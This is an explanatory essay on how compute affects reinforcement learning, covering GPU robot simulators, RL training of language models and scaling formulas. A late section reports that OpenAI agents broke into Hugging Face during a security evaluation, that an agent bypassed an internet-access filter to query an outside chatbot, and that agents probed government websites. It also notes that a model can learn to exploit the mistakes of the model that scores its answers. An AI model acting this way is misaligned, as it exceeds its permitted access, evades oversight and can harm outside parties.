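Most robot controllers learn in simulation, because trial and error on a real machine is slow and can break it. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot to walk by training on the real machine, but they warn that tuning a learning algorithm this way may be impractical.

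At each step of simulated training, a physics engine calculates how the robot moves, a program computes the observation and the reward, and the network picks the next action. For years the physics ran on ordinary processors and the network on a GPU, so data had to move between them at every step. That transfer can be up to 50 times slower than the GPU's own calculations, according to *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021).

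NVIDIA's simulator *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) runs both the physics and the learning on the GPU. It puts thousands of copies of a robot into one large scene and prevents them from colliding with each other. A single table stores 13 numbers for each moving part: three for position, four for orientation, three for velocity and three for rate of rotation. The physics engine updates the whole table at once, and the learning program reads it from the same memory without copying it. This suits a GPU, which is built to perform the same operation on many rows at once. A 64-core CPU that runs one copy per thread can handle up to 128 copies, while one GPU can handle tens of thousands.

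Makoviychuk and colleagues' clearest example of the speed-up is an animated human figure that learns to imitate recorded movements such as a spin-kick. An earlier implementation took about 30 hours on 16 processor cores, while Isaac Gym took 6 minutes on one A100 GPU. Both used a similar amount of experience, about 39 million samples, so better sample efficiency can't explain the 300-fold speed-up. Isaac Gym processed roughly 108,000 samples a second, compared with 360 for the earlier implementation. The saving in money is smaller than 300-fold because an A100 costs much more than 16 cores.

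### The same robot hand on two systems

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. OpenAI reused its OpenAI Five training system unmodified, so the objection about processor costs applies directly. Three years later, the Isaac Gym team set up the same task on one GPU. The score is the number of targets the hand reaches in a row before it drops the block or runs out of time.

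| | OpenAI, 2018 | Isaac Gym, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6,144 processor cores and 8 V100 GPUs | one A100 GPU |
| Time to reach 20 in a row, network without memory | 30 hours | about 1 hour |
| Time to reach 37 in a row, network with memory | 17 hours | about 6 hours |

The difference in cost is larger than the difference in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a processor core costs one cent an hour and either kind of GPU costs $3 an hour. OpenAI's 30-hour run would then cost about $2,560, nearly three quarters of it for the cores, and the equivalent run in Isaac Gym would cost $3. For the network with memory, the kind OpenAI relied on for the real hand, the costs would be about $1,450 and $18, an 80-fold saving.

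Part of that saving may come from an easier task. Makoviychuk and colleagues used a different reward and network. They also left out delays in the robot's response and slack in its motors, and they did not test the result on a physical hand. OpenAI had added those two effects to its simulator, along with others such as lost tracking markers and small random forces. When Andrychowicz and colleagues removed all of these effects, training went faster, but the median score on the real hand fell from 13 targets in a row to 2.

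The stronger evidence is a controller that does work on a real hand. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) trained one in Isaac Gym, with response delays included, on 8 A40 GPUs, which fit in one well-equipped server. By their count, OpenAI had used 400 servers with 32 cores each, plus 32 V100s, for the same task of turning a block. They don't consider the results directly comparable, because their hand has four fingers and costs about a tenth as much as OpenAI's, but their camera-based system outperformed OpenAI's best camera-based one.

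### Walking in minutes

Rudin and colleagues used Isaac Gym to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. On one workstation GPU it learned to walk on flat ground in under 4 minutes, and on slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles in under 20. Earlier learned controllers for rough ground had taken between 12 and 120 hours to train. The 20-minute run used 4,096 simulated robots, each taking 24 steps between updates of the network, for 1,500 updates:

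4,096 × 24 × 1,500 ≈ 147 million steps

The controller acts 50 times a second, so the training equals 34 days of continuous walking by one robot. Each simulated robot contributed 12 minutes.

Even with a faster simulator, the team had to adapt PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, to so many robots. With more robots and the same amount of experience per update, each robot takes fewer steps between updates. At 16,384 robots, each would take only 6 steps, about an eighth of a second, which is too short for the algorithm to connect actions with their consequences. Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered below about 25 steps. Beyond about 4,000 robots, the simulator's speed also stopped growing in proportion to the number of robots. The team therefore got the best results with 2,048 to 4,096 robots and could not use the GPU's full capacity, so a bigger chip alone would probably have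 helped very little.

The researchers also started each robot on easy terrain and moved it up a level of difficulty when it got across. A robot that covered less than half the distance it was told to walk moved down a level. When an episode ended only because time had run out, the algorithm added an estimate of the reward the robot would have gone on to collect. This raised the total reward by 10% to 20%. The researchers also simplified the robot's shape so that the simulator had fewer possible collisions to check.

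The gain over earlier work therefore comes from a combination of a newer chip, a new simulator and a better-adapted algorithm, and the controllers being compared are not equal. Rudin and colleagues aimed for fast training and say that other techniques would give a more robust result. They say the earlier controller that took 120 hours to train was outstandingly robust in bad conditions. On the real robot, they had to limit their own controller to 0.6 metres a second because the robot's map of the ground, built from its sensors, was inaccurate.

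A comparison on humanoid robots isolates the algorithm's contribution more clearly. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with FastSAC and FastTD3, two algorithms that reuse stored experience as DQN does. FastSAC and FastTD3 learned within 15 minutes to walk on rough ground while being pushed. PPO was well behind, and it struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds. All three trained on the same gaming GPU, an RTX 4090, in the same simulated conditions, so the difference comes from the algorithms and how well the team had tuned them. Tuning mattered a lot, since a straightforward version of FastSAC had been unstable.

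As in the Atari experiments, reusing experience helps most when new experience is slow to produce, and simulating a humanoid on uneven ground is slow even on a GPU. Robots made by Unitree and Booster then walked using the trained controllers. A Unitree robot also danced for more than two minutes, although training for that kind of task took four larger GPUs.

### Moving the physics back to the processor

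Ordinary processors have recently become competitive again. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran the physics on a desktop processor and the learning on an RTX 4090. With the FastSAC algorithm, training a humanoid to walk took 3.0 minutes, compared with 18.3 for systems that run both on the same GPU, and training it to follow recorded human movements took 18.5 minutes, compared with 58.8.

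When the simulator and the learning program share a GPU, they compete for its computing time. Moving the physics to an otherwise mostly idle processor lets both run at the same time. PPO gains little from this because it needs new experience before each update. With PPO, the two arrangements took about the same time, between 109 and 121 minutes.

The processor simulators are fast because they advance many robots together in batches, much as Isaac Gym does. On a robot-hand task, one of them reached 184,000 steps a second on Apple's A18 Pro, a phone chip, and 1.1 million on a laptop chip. Isaac Gym peaked at 150,000 on an A100 with its own hand task in 2021. The hands, the physics and the method of counting differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the processor's price was a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2018. Much of the expense came from software that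 used processors inefficiently.

Jia and colleagues don't claim that GPU simulation is obsolete. They tested one processor with one GPU, and larger installations could favour a different arrangement. They also expect smaller gains for robots that learn from camera images, where drawing and interpreting the images takes most of the time.

### How much of the gain came from faster chips

For the robot hand, the chips' share can be estimated roughly. The A100 has about 2.5 times the V100's peak speed for low-precision arithmetic. Set against the 80-fold saving for the network with memory, that gives

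ln 2.5 / ln 80 = 0.92 / 4.38 ≈ 21%

on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 79% comes from moving the physics to the GPU, from the changes to the task and from different training settings. The 21% is probably generous, since physics simulation does not benefit fully from low-precision arithmetic. A direct measurement would require timing the same training program on both GPUs.

This calculation counts only the improvement from one GPU to the next as hardware progress. Over many years, GPUs had become far better than ordinary processors at parallel arithmetic, and the new simulator let robotics researchers use that advantage. NVIDIA researchers had already run robot physics on a GPU in 2018, but their system copied the results back to the ordinary processor at every step to compute observations and rewards. Isaac Gym, on a newer GPU, trained a simulated humanoid to the same standard four times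 as fast as that system. So with better software, OpenAI could perhaps have trained its robot hand on a few GPUs in 2018. As in chess, the hardware seems to have been ready before the software, and part of the gain depended on both.

The walking experiments measure the effect of software more directly. Jia and colleagues kept the GPU and the algorithm fixed and trained about six times as fast on the walking task by reorganising the work. If chip performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, a sixfold gain would take four and a half years. Seo and colleagues kept the GPU and simulator fixed and changed the algorithm, which succeeded where PPO struggled.

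These results support the claim that cheaper hardware makes competent agents affordable, provided somebody can rewrite the environment. Engineers can write a new physics engine for a robot, but if the environment is a commercial game such as Dota 2, its publisher would have to rebuild it, so the 2018 objection still applies to such games. The 300-fold speed-up for the animated figure also shows why the price trend for one kind of chip is a poor guide to the cost of training an agent.

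### The gap between simulation and reality

A controller that works in a simulator often fails on the machine, because the simulator gets some of the physics wrong. OpenAI's simulated hand, for example, had forces acting directly on the joints, whereas the real one pulls on tendons. Andrychowicz and colleagues measured the resulting loss, stopping each trial after 50 targets in a row:

| Object | Median in simulation | Median on the real hand |
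|---|---|---|
| Block, tracked with markers | 50 | 13 |
| Block, tracked by cameras | 33 | 11.5 |
| Eight-sided prism, tracked with markers | 30 | 5 |

The medians for the real hand come from only 10 trials each, and individual scores for the marker-tracked block ranged from 1 to 50.

The gap would have been wider without domain randomisation, which means changing the simulator's physics from one episode to the next. OpenAI varied friction, the block's weight, motor strength and gravity. The network has a memory, so it can use the first few seconds to adapt to how its current hand behaves. Without any randomisation, the median on the real hand was 0.

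Randomisation uses a lot of compute. The hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in one fixed simulator and about 100 years to do equally well across all the variations, which raised training time from 1.5 hours to 50. About 97% of the experience therefore went into making the controller robust. Cheaper computing directly improves performance on a real robot in this case, which is a large part of why fast simulators have mattered so much.

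Handa and colleagues automated how much the simulator varies each physical property. Their program widens a property's range when the hand averages more than 20 targets in a row at the edge of the current range, and narrows it when the average falls below 5. The range for the cube's friction began at 0.3 to 0.9 times the standard value and ended at 0.01 to 1.60 times. The program used 40% of the simulated copies to test the edges of the ranges.

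But randomisation can prepare a controller only for what its designers thought to vary. OpenAI's hand rotated a ball only a few times, perhaps because the team had not varied the settings that govern rolling. The block also sometimes got caught in a screw hole that the simulator did not include. More compute would not have fixed either problem unless someone also noticed it and changed the simulator. Seo and colleagues say researchers normally train a controller, watch it fail on the robot, correct the simulator and train again. Cutting each round of training from days to minutes speeds up this cycle, but people still have to find the errors.

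### Correcting the simulator with real flights

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, shows how a small amount of real data can help. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports its races against three human champions on a seven-gate track. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second. It flew using only its onboard sensors and computer.

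The controller is a two-layer network trained by RL in simulation. The team first had a simulation-trained controller fly the real track while motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's exact position. They compared these records with the drone's estimates of its position and the simulator's predictions of its motion, and found errors in both. They built statistical models of these errors, added them to the simulator and continued training there. Kaufmann and colleagues call the error models instrumental in getting the controller to work on the real drone.

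The Swift team also tested conventional methods, which plan a path in advance and then follow it. These did as well as Swift or better in an idealised simulation, with simple physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, but their performance collapsed with realistic errors. Swift's advantage came from learning to handle those errors, which it could do only because the team had measured them.

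Those measurements apply to one drone, one set of sensors and one track. A new venue would need new flights, and a change in lighting can make Swift's vision fail. Human pilots adapt to such changes. They can also carry on after a crash, which Swift never learned to do. Swift also takes no account of its opponent, and 4 of its 10 losses came from colliding with the other drone. It reacts faster than expert pilots, in 40 milliseconds compared with their average of 220, but its camera takes only a quarter as many pictures a second as theirs.

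### Hands, soft objects and real-world trials in 2026

By 2026, training a humanoid to walk takes minutes on a desktop computer. Jia and colleagues tested their system on six tasks with real robots. Manipulation is harder, partly because contact is difficult to simulate. When fingers turn a cube, points of contact constantly appear and vanish, but a GPU works best when every copy of the simulation performs the same calculations in the same order. Jia and colleagues see the largest advantage for CPUs in tasks with complex contact. Their system simulates only rigid bodies, not cloth, soft objects or liquids.

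Researchers still use the cube task from DeXtreme as a test in simulation. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) trains each version of its hand controller for 2 billion steps, about 14 times as many as Rudin and colleagues used for walking on rough ground. Its best version averages 12.3 targets in a row at a fixed level of randomisation, and uses patterns from human hand postures to guide what the robot tries without limiting its movements. A version that controls the hand only through those patterns did poorly, since turning a large cube may require finger positions that are rare in people. Even with billions of simulated steps, the way the robot explores still affects the result.

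Trials on real robots have not become faster in the same way. A simulator can produce a month of walking in 20 minutes, but ten trials on a real hand take as long as they did in 2018. Hardware also breaks, which Andrychowicz and colleagues name as one of the main difficulties of their project. Repairs took time and often changed how the hand behaved, so they had to collect their results at different times on what were, in effect, slightly different robots. Handa and colleagues smoothed their hand's movements partly to keep the motor cables from burning.

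## Reinforcement learning on language models: how far extra compute carries

A language model's RL environment can be a list of questions and a program that checks the answers, with no physics engine, so nearly all the computation runs on AI chips. Cheaper chips should therefore lower the cost of RL more directly for language models than they did for Dota 2. Developers have increased RL compute very quickly since 2024, but researchers disagree about how much each further increase will improve capability.

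### Sampling answers and reinforcing the correct ones

Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. RL starts from this pretrained model, called the base model. In RL, the model is the agent, each token it writes is an action, and it receives a reward only when the answer is complete.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the process in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It then built R1, the version meant for general use, by alternating RL with training on selected examples of good answers.

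At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. For a maths question, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming question, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. A separate reward encouraged the model to mark off its reasoning from its answer. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

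advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, then ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, learns a separate estimate of the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

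DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%.

R1-Zero also learned to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. Longer answers take more test-time compute, so the 62-point gain did not come from training compute alone. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

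### What the training cost

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. The run produced 10,400 × 512 ≈ 5.3 million answers, so each answer took a little over a minute of one GPU's time, including the updates to the network.

DeepSeek later put the training cost at $294,000. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s. That is about 41,000 GPU-hours, so the cost would be about $7 per GPU-hour, which is high for that chip. Including R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours lowers the rate to about $2, so the $294,000 probably covers both models.

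The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for training R1 doesn't cover the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the base model's cost at about $6 million, while The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. DeepSeek also ran preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips and employed people to rewrite and check sample answers for R1.

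Still, a group that can download a strong base model could afford a run like this. That is fairly good evidence that cheap computing makes competent agents affordable. Their price should keep falling with the price of AI chips, because most of the computing goes to running the model itself. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, 64 of every 80 GPUs were used only to generate answers. Checking the answers can also take a long time, but DeepSeek runs the checks while the GPUs work on something else.

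### Why a weak base model would learn almost nothing

If all 16 answers to a question receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that is right 15.6% of the time gets at least one of 16 answers right with probability

1 − (1 − 0.156)¹⁶ ≈ 93%

if all questions are equally hard. A model that is right once in 10,000 tries has a 0.16% chance. With 32 questions per step, it would see a useful question about once every 20 steps, or some 530 times in a run as long as R1-Zero's. It would still learn to format its answers, since that reward is easy to earn.

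More compute could in principle make up for this. To get back to a 93% chance, the weak model would have to write about 27,000 answers per question instead of 16, which would take about 1,700 times as much compute. Pretraining therefore makes success common enough for RL to reinforce in R1-Zero, as recorded human games did for AlphaStar.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that RL mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, on maths problems and compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after RL training. The average number of different strategies per question, as classified by another language model, fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

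But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies could be new, though many are probably just rare. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in 16 samples.

Results from repeated attempts are mixed too. After RL, the model usually solved more maths problems on its first try but fewer within 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% for one try and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 tries. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can produce either pattern, so solving a wider range of problems need not mean that the model has learned a new way to reason.

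Khatri and colleagues' results also show how much the starting model matters. They applied the same RL method to a model with 8 billion parameters and to a much larger one, Llama-4 Scout. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Predicting their relative performance from GPU-hours of RL alone would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

### How quickly developers have increased RL compute

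According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. At the recent rate of hardware progress, cheaper chips alone would take nearly six years to provide a tenfold increase, so the developers must have got most of it by spending more and by giving RL a larger share of their chips.

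These disclosures give little detail. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggests that RL took about as much compute as pretraining, but the chart has no numbers on it. In April 2026, Meta reported that the training scores of its model Muse Spark rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, but this doesn't show how much compute those steps used. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a frontier RL run, larger than any other it had planned, for safety reasons.

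An outside forecaster can therefore say that RL compute has grown from a few percent of pretraining compute to perhaps a comparable amount at some companies, but can't reliably estimate the share for any current frontier model.

### Two formulas for the returns

Khatri and colleagues describe the returns with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly after C GPU-hours of RL. R₀ is its starting score, A is the score it approaches as compute grows without limit, C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

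The competing formula is log-linear, with the same gain k from every tenfold increase in compute:

R(C) = R_ref + k × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. The table compares the two formulas using invented values: R₀ = 0.40, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 10⁴ GPU-hours. The log-linear formula starts from the same score at 10⁴ GPU-hours, and k = 0.115 gives it the same slope there.

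| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 × 10⁴ | 0.533 | 0.535 |
| 10⁵ | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| 10⁶ | 0.598 | 0.730 |

The two formulas' predictions differ by about a tenth of a percentage point after compute doubles, which is too little for any ordinary test to detect, but by 13 points after it increases a hundredfold. Under the sigmoid, the last 900,000 GPU-hours add almost nothing to the score, while under the log-linear formula they add as much as each earlier tenfold increase did. The log-linear formula must eventually fail because the score can't exceed 100%, but it could hold for as long as anyone can afford to train.

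### A forecast tested to 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to test their formula. They held back 1,000 problems from a collection of about 53,000 maths problems and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Every 100 steps, the model answered each held-back problem 16 times, and the average share of correct answers gave one point on the curve.

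For the largest run, the team fitted the sigmoid to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and then kept training to 100,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual curve levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same results gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves everything. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 changed the power law's ceiling to 0.74 and left the sigmoid's at 0.645. Based on three smaller repeated runs, the team adopted an error margin of ±0.02 for the ceiling.

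Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) calls this the first definitive paper on the subject. The forecast is accurate, but it covers only a doubling of compute within a single run, on questions from the same collection as the training data. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues' Elo laws for StarPilot and Craftax predicted separate runs a hundred times larger than the runs used to fit them. The sigmoid also applies only to stable training methods. The team's original method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the answers exceeded the length limit.

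The more important result is that different methods had different ceilings. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing rounding errors. The GPUs that generate answers and the GPUs that update the network run different software, so rounding leads them to calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors can distort it.

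This creates a problem for effective compute, which treats better software as a multiplier on compute. If a method has a ceiling of 0.52, no amount of compute takes it to 0.61, so an improvement that lets it reach 0.61 has an infinite multiplier at that score. At a score of 0.50, the same improvement might have a multiplier of two or three, so a single number for software progress can't represent its effect at both scores.

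The ceilings depend on what else is in the method. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then removed the rounding fix, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but the larger Scout model did worse. Removing any single component from the final method left the ceiling within the error margin and mostly changed how quickly the model approached it.

Some choices do worse in short training runs but better in long ones. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final score. Using more questions per update had the same effect. Khatri and colleagues connect this with Sutton's essay, since a researcher with little compute would have picked the methods that do worse at scale. Their formula reduces this risk by estimating a run's ceiling before the run reaches it, though the estimate still takes thousands of GPU-hours.

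### Predictions outside the training questions

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the formulas still work on benchmarks from outside the training collection. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute. One run used 48,000 maths problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems.

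Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. Predictions of maths benchmark scores and of average scores were reliable up to twice the compute. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable because scores on individual benchmarks fluctuated during training.

The two runs also favoured different formulas. The maths run stayed close to the log-linear prediction. Adding a fairly small set of coding problems made the other run begin to level off, so the sigmoid did better and the log-linear formula predicted scores that were increasingly too high. Nobody could have known this from the first 200 steps.

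Cheng and colleagues offer a reason both formulas fit so well at first. In a simplified mathematical model with one training question, they prove that each formula approximates the true curve over a short stretch, with an error that grows with the square of the stretch's length. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for either formula beyond the range of the data.

RL on one subject can also make a model worse at others. Qwen and Google's open model Gemma both improved at maths after training on the same problems, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Anyone claiming that ten times the RL compute will improve "capability" needs to specify the capability, the training tasks and the base model.

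### Ord's argument that RL scales badly

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues in *How well does RL scale?* (2025) that RL improves models very little per unit of compute. He starts from charts OpenAI published with o1, which show accuracy on the AIME rising with the logarithm of RL compute and, about twice as steeply, with the logarithm of test-time compute. If so, using ten times as much test-time compute raises accuracy about as much as using a hundred times as much RL compute.

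Ord then asks what it would take for RL to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which has required about 100 times more pretraining compute. He estimates that test-time compute would have to grow about 1,000-fold for the same effect. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold steps, it would have to grow by

(10³)² = 10⁶

or a million times. The information in the reward helps to explain this. In pretraining, every token of text gives the model something to learn from. In RL, a model may write tens of thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right.

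Scaling up RL at first added little to total training compute because RL began as such a small part of it. With RL at 3.75% of pretraining compute, as for R1-Zero, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 3.5, and the one after that by 8. If Grok 4's RL already uses as much compute as its pretraining, developers can no longer scale up RL tenfold without greatly increasing the total, and a further millionfold increase is far beyond the world's supply of chips and electricity.

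The figure of a million is much less certain than it sounds. Jones's Hex agents needed about 15 times as much search to match ten times the training, or 225 times as much to match a hundred times the training. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000 instead of a million. The estimate also relies on one model family and one maths test. Percentage points on a test are a poor unit, since going from 85% to 95% may be much harder than going from 45% to 55%. If the sigmoid is right, the return on a tenfold increase isn't constant either, and in the invented example it falls from 8 points to under 2.

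Readers of Ord's essay questioned its use of Grok 4 as evidence, since a chart without numbers shows little except that xAI used more RL than before. Some thought that RL can teach new skills, in which case o1's early results on the AIME may understate RL's value. Others pointed out that Ord had measured the methods of 2024, and that companies have a strong incentive to find better ones and keep them secret. Khatri and colleagues' results give this objection some support, because changes in method raised the performance ceiling, which extra compute could not do.

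A sceptical reader replied that this only assumes a new source of progress will appear just as the old one runs out. Researchers have worked on RL efficiency for decades, and nobody can say whether the next large gain will take two years or twenty. Both sides have a point. Savings are common in RL, including a fivefold saving in OpenAI's Rerun and KataGo's claimed fiftyfold saving. But even multiplied together, those two give only a 250-fold saving.

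Ord seems right that the next few tenfold increases in compute will cost far more than the first ones did. It is less clear whether progress will slow as a result. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been rising faster since late 2024, and the faster pace has continued well after Ord's essay, but we can't tell from the index how much of the faster rise came from RL.

Using more compute when the model is in use has limits too. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens per attempt on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program. They compared the agents with the simplest alternative, starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. That alternative gains exactly 400 Elo for every tenfold increase in tokens, because it is the same as Jones's model in which each player draws random numbers and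 the highest wins.

At first, the agents improved faster than this, but at the largest budgets all four gained less from continuing than they would have from starting again. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 Elo higher than using them in a single long session. The best human contestants kept improving for days without this slowdown.

### The supply of good environments

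More chips help RL only if there are environments worth training in. For a language model, an environment consists of a task, any tools or files the task requires, and an automatic way to score the result. Scoring is often the hard part. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

Even for programming problems, DeepSeek had to create its own tests. It collected 7,655 problems from two contest sites that keep their tests private and had one of its models write programs to generate new ones. It then discarded tests that failed correct solutions and kept those that exposed wrong ones. For qualities such as helpfulness, it trained a second model to score answers. It used those scores as a reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training with them could teach R1 to exploit the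 scoring model's mistakes instead of giving better answers.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that better RL environments would soon cause a jump in progress. The argument for a jump is that companies had scaled up RL compute while training on poor tasks, so they had yet to see what RL could do. Greenblatt thinks that better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that the existing trend depends on a steady supply of such improvements. He adds that if companies now put more effort into environments, they will take it from other work that was nearly as useful.

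He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that AI systems will soon build their own environments. He thinks they will probably help people build mediocre ones before they can build good ones alone, so he expects the effect to be gradual. He thinks a breakthrough is possible but sees no particular reason to expect one soon.

If Greenblatt is right, some of the gains on a chart of capability against compute are due to the people who designed the tasks rather than to compute. Cheng and colleagues' experiment shows how large that contribution can be. Qwen's ability to solve a programming contest problem at least once in 1,024 tries moved in one direction after training on maths alone and in the opposite direction when 5,000 coding problems were added.

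The cost of building environments also limits the savings from cheaper chips. One suggestion in the discussion of Greenblatt's argument was that a company might reasonably spend about as much on building an environment as on the compute to train in it. For a hard software task, that compute was roughly estimated at $10 to $1,000, assuming $0.10 to $1 per attempt. Mechanize, which builds environments, assumed $7.50 per attempt (500,000 tokens at $15 per million). With 64 attempts per use and five uses of the task, the compute comes to $2,400.

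Suppose a company spends $1,000 on building an environment and $1,000 on training in it. After four years of hardware progress at the recent rate, the same training would cost about $200, bringing the total to about $1,200. The total would fall by only 40%, although the cost of compute would fall by 80%. Building the environment would then account for five sixths of the total, unless AI systems had made that work cheaper too.

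### When safety decisions held back the runs

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its RL training because of a security incident, not a shortage of chips. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused RL training for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold until August 28.

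A second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models in settings where they could operate tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

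A short pause makes little difference to a long trend. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been, which is far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of a model's compute. A three-month delay would leave it about a third lower. The September pause had no fixed end, so a forecaster who knew OpenAI's supply of chips could not have worked out the date of the next large run from it.

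Such delays are more likely to affect RL than pretraining. A model takes no actions while it learns to predict text, but an agent that practises with tools can do harm during training, as the September incident showed. As developers move more of their compute into this kind of RL, their safeguards will increasingly determine when they can use that compute.

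## Language models across developers: how well training compute predicts benchmark scores

Khatri's and Zheng's teams forecast results for one method at a time, using their own pilot runs. Investors and regulators usually have much less information, and they want to predict a language model's capability from its training compute alone, whoever builds it. Testing whether that is possible requires a capability scale that covers models from many developers, and a compute figure for each model.

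### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two. Weak models all score close to zero and strong ones all score close to the maximum, so no single test can compare a model from 2020 with one from 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

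score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
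|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Ho and his co-authors fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the formula reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models as closely as possible. Two models can be compared even if they weren't scored on the same test, because other models share tests with each of them. The fit doesn't use training compute or release dates, so the method can't itself create a relationship between capability and compute.

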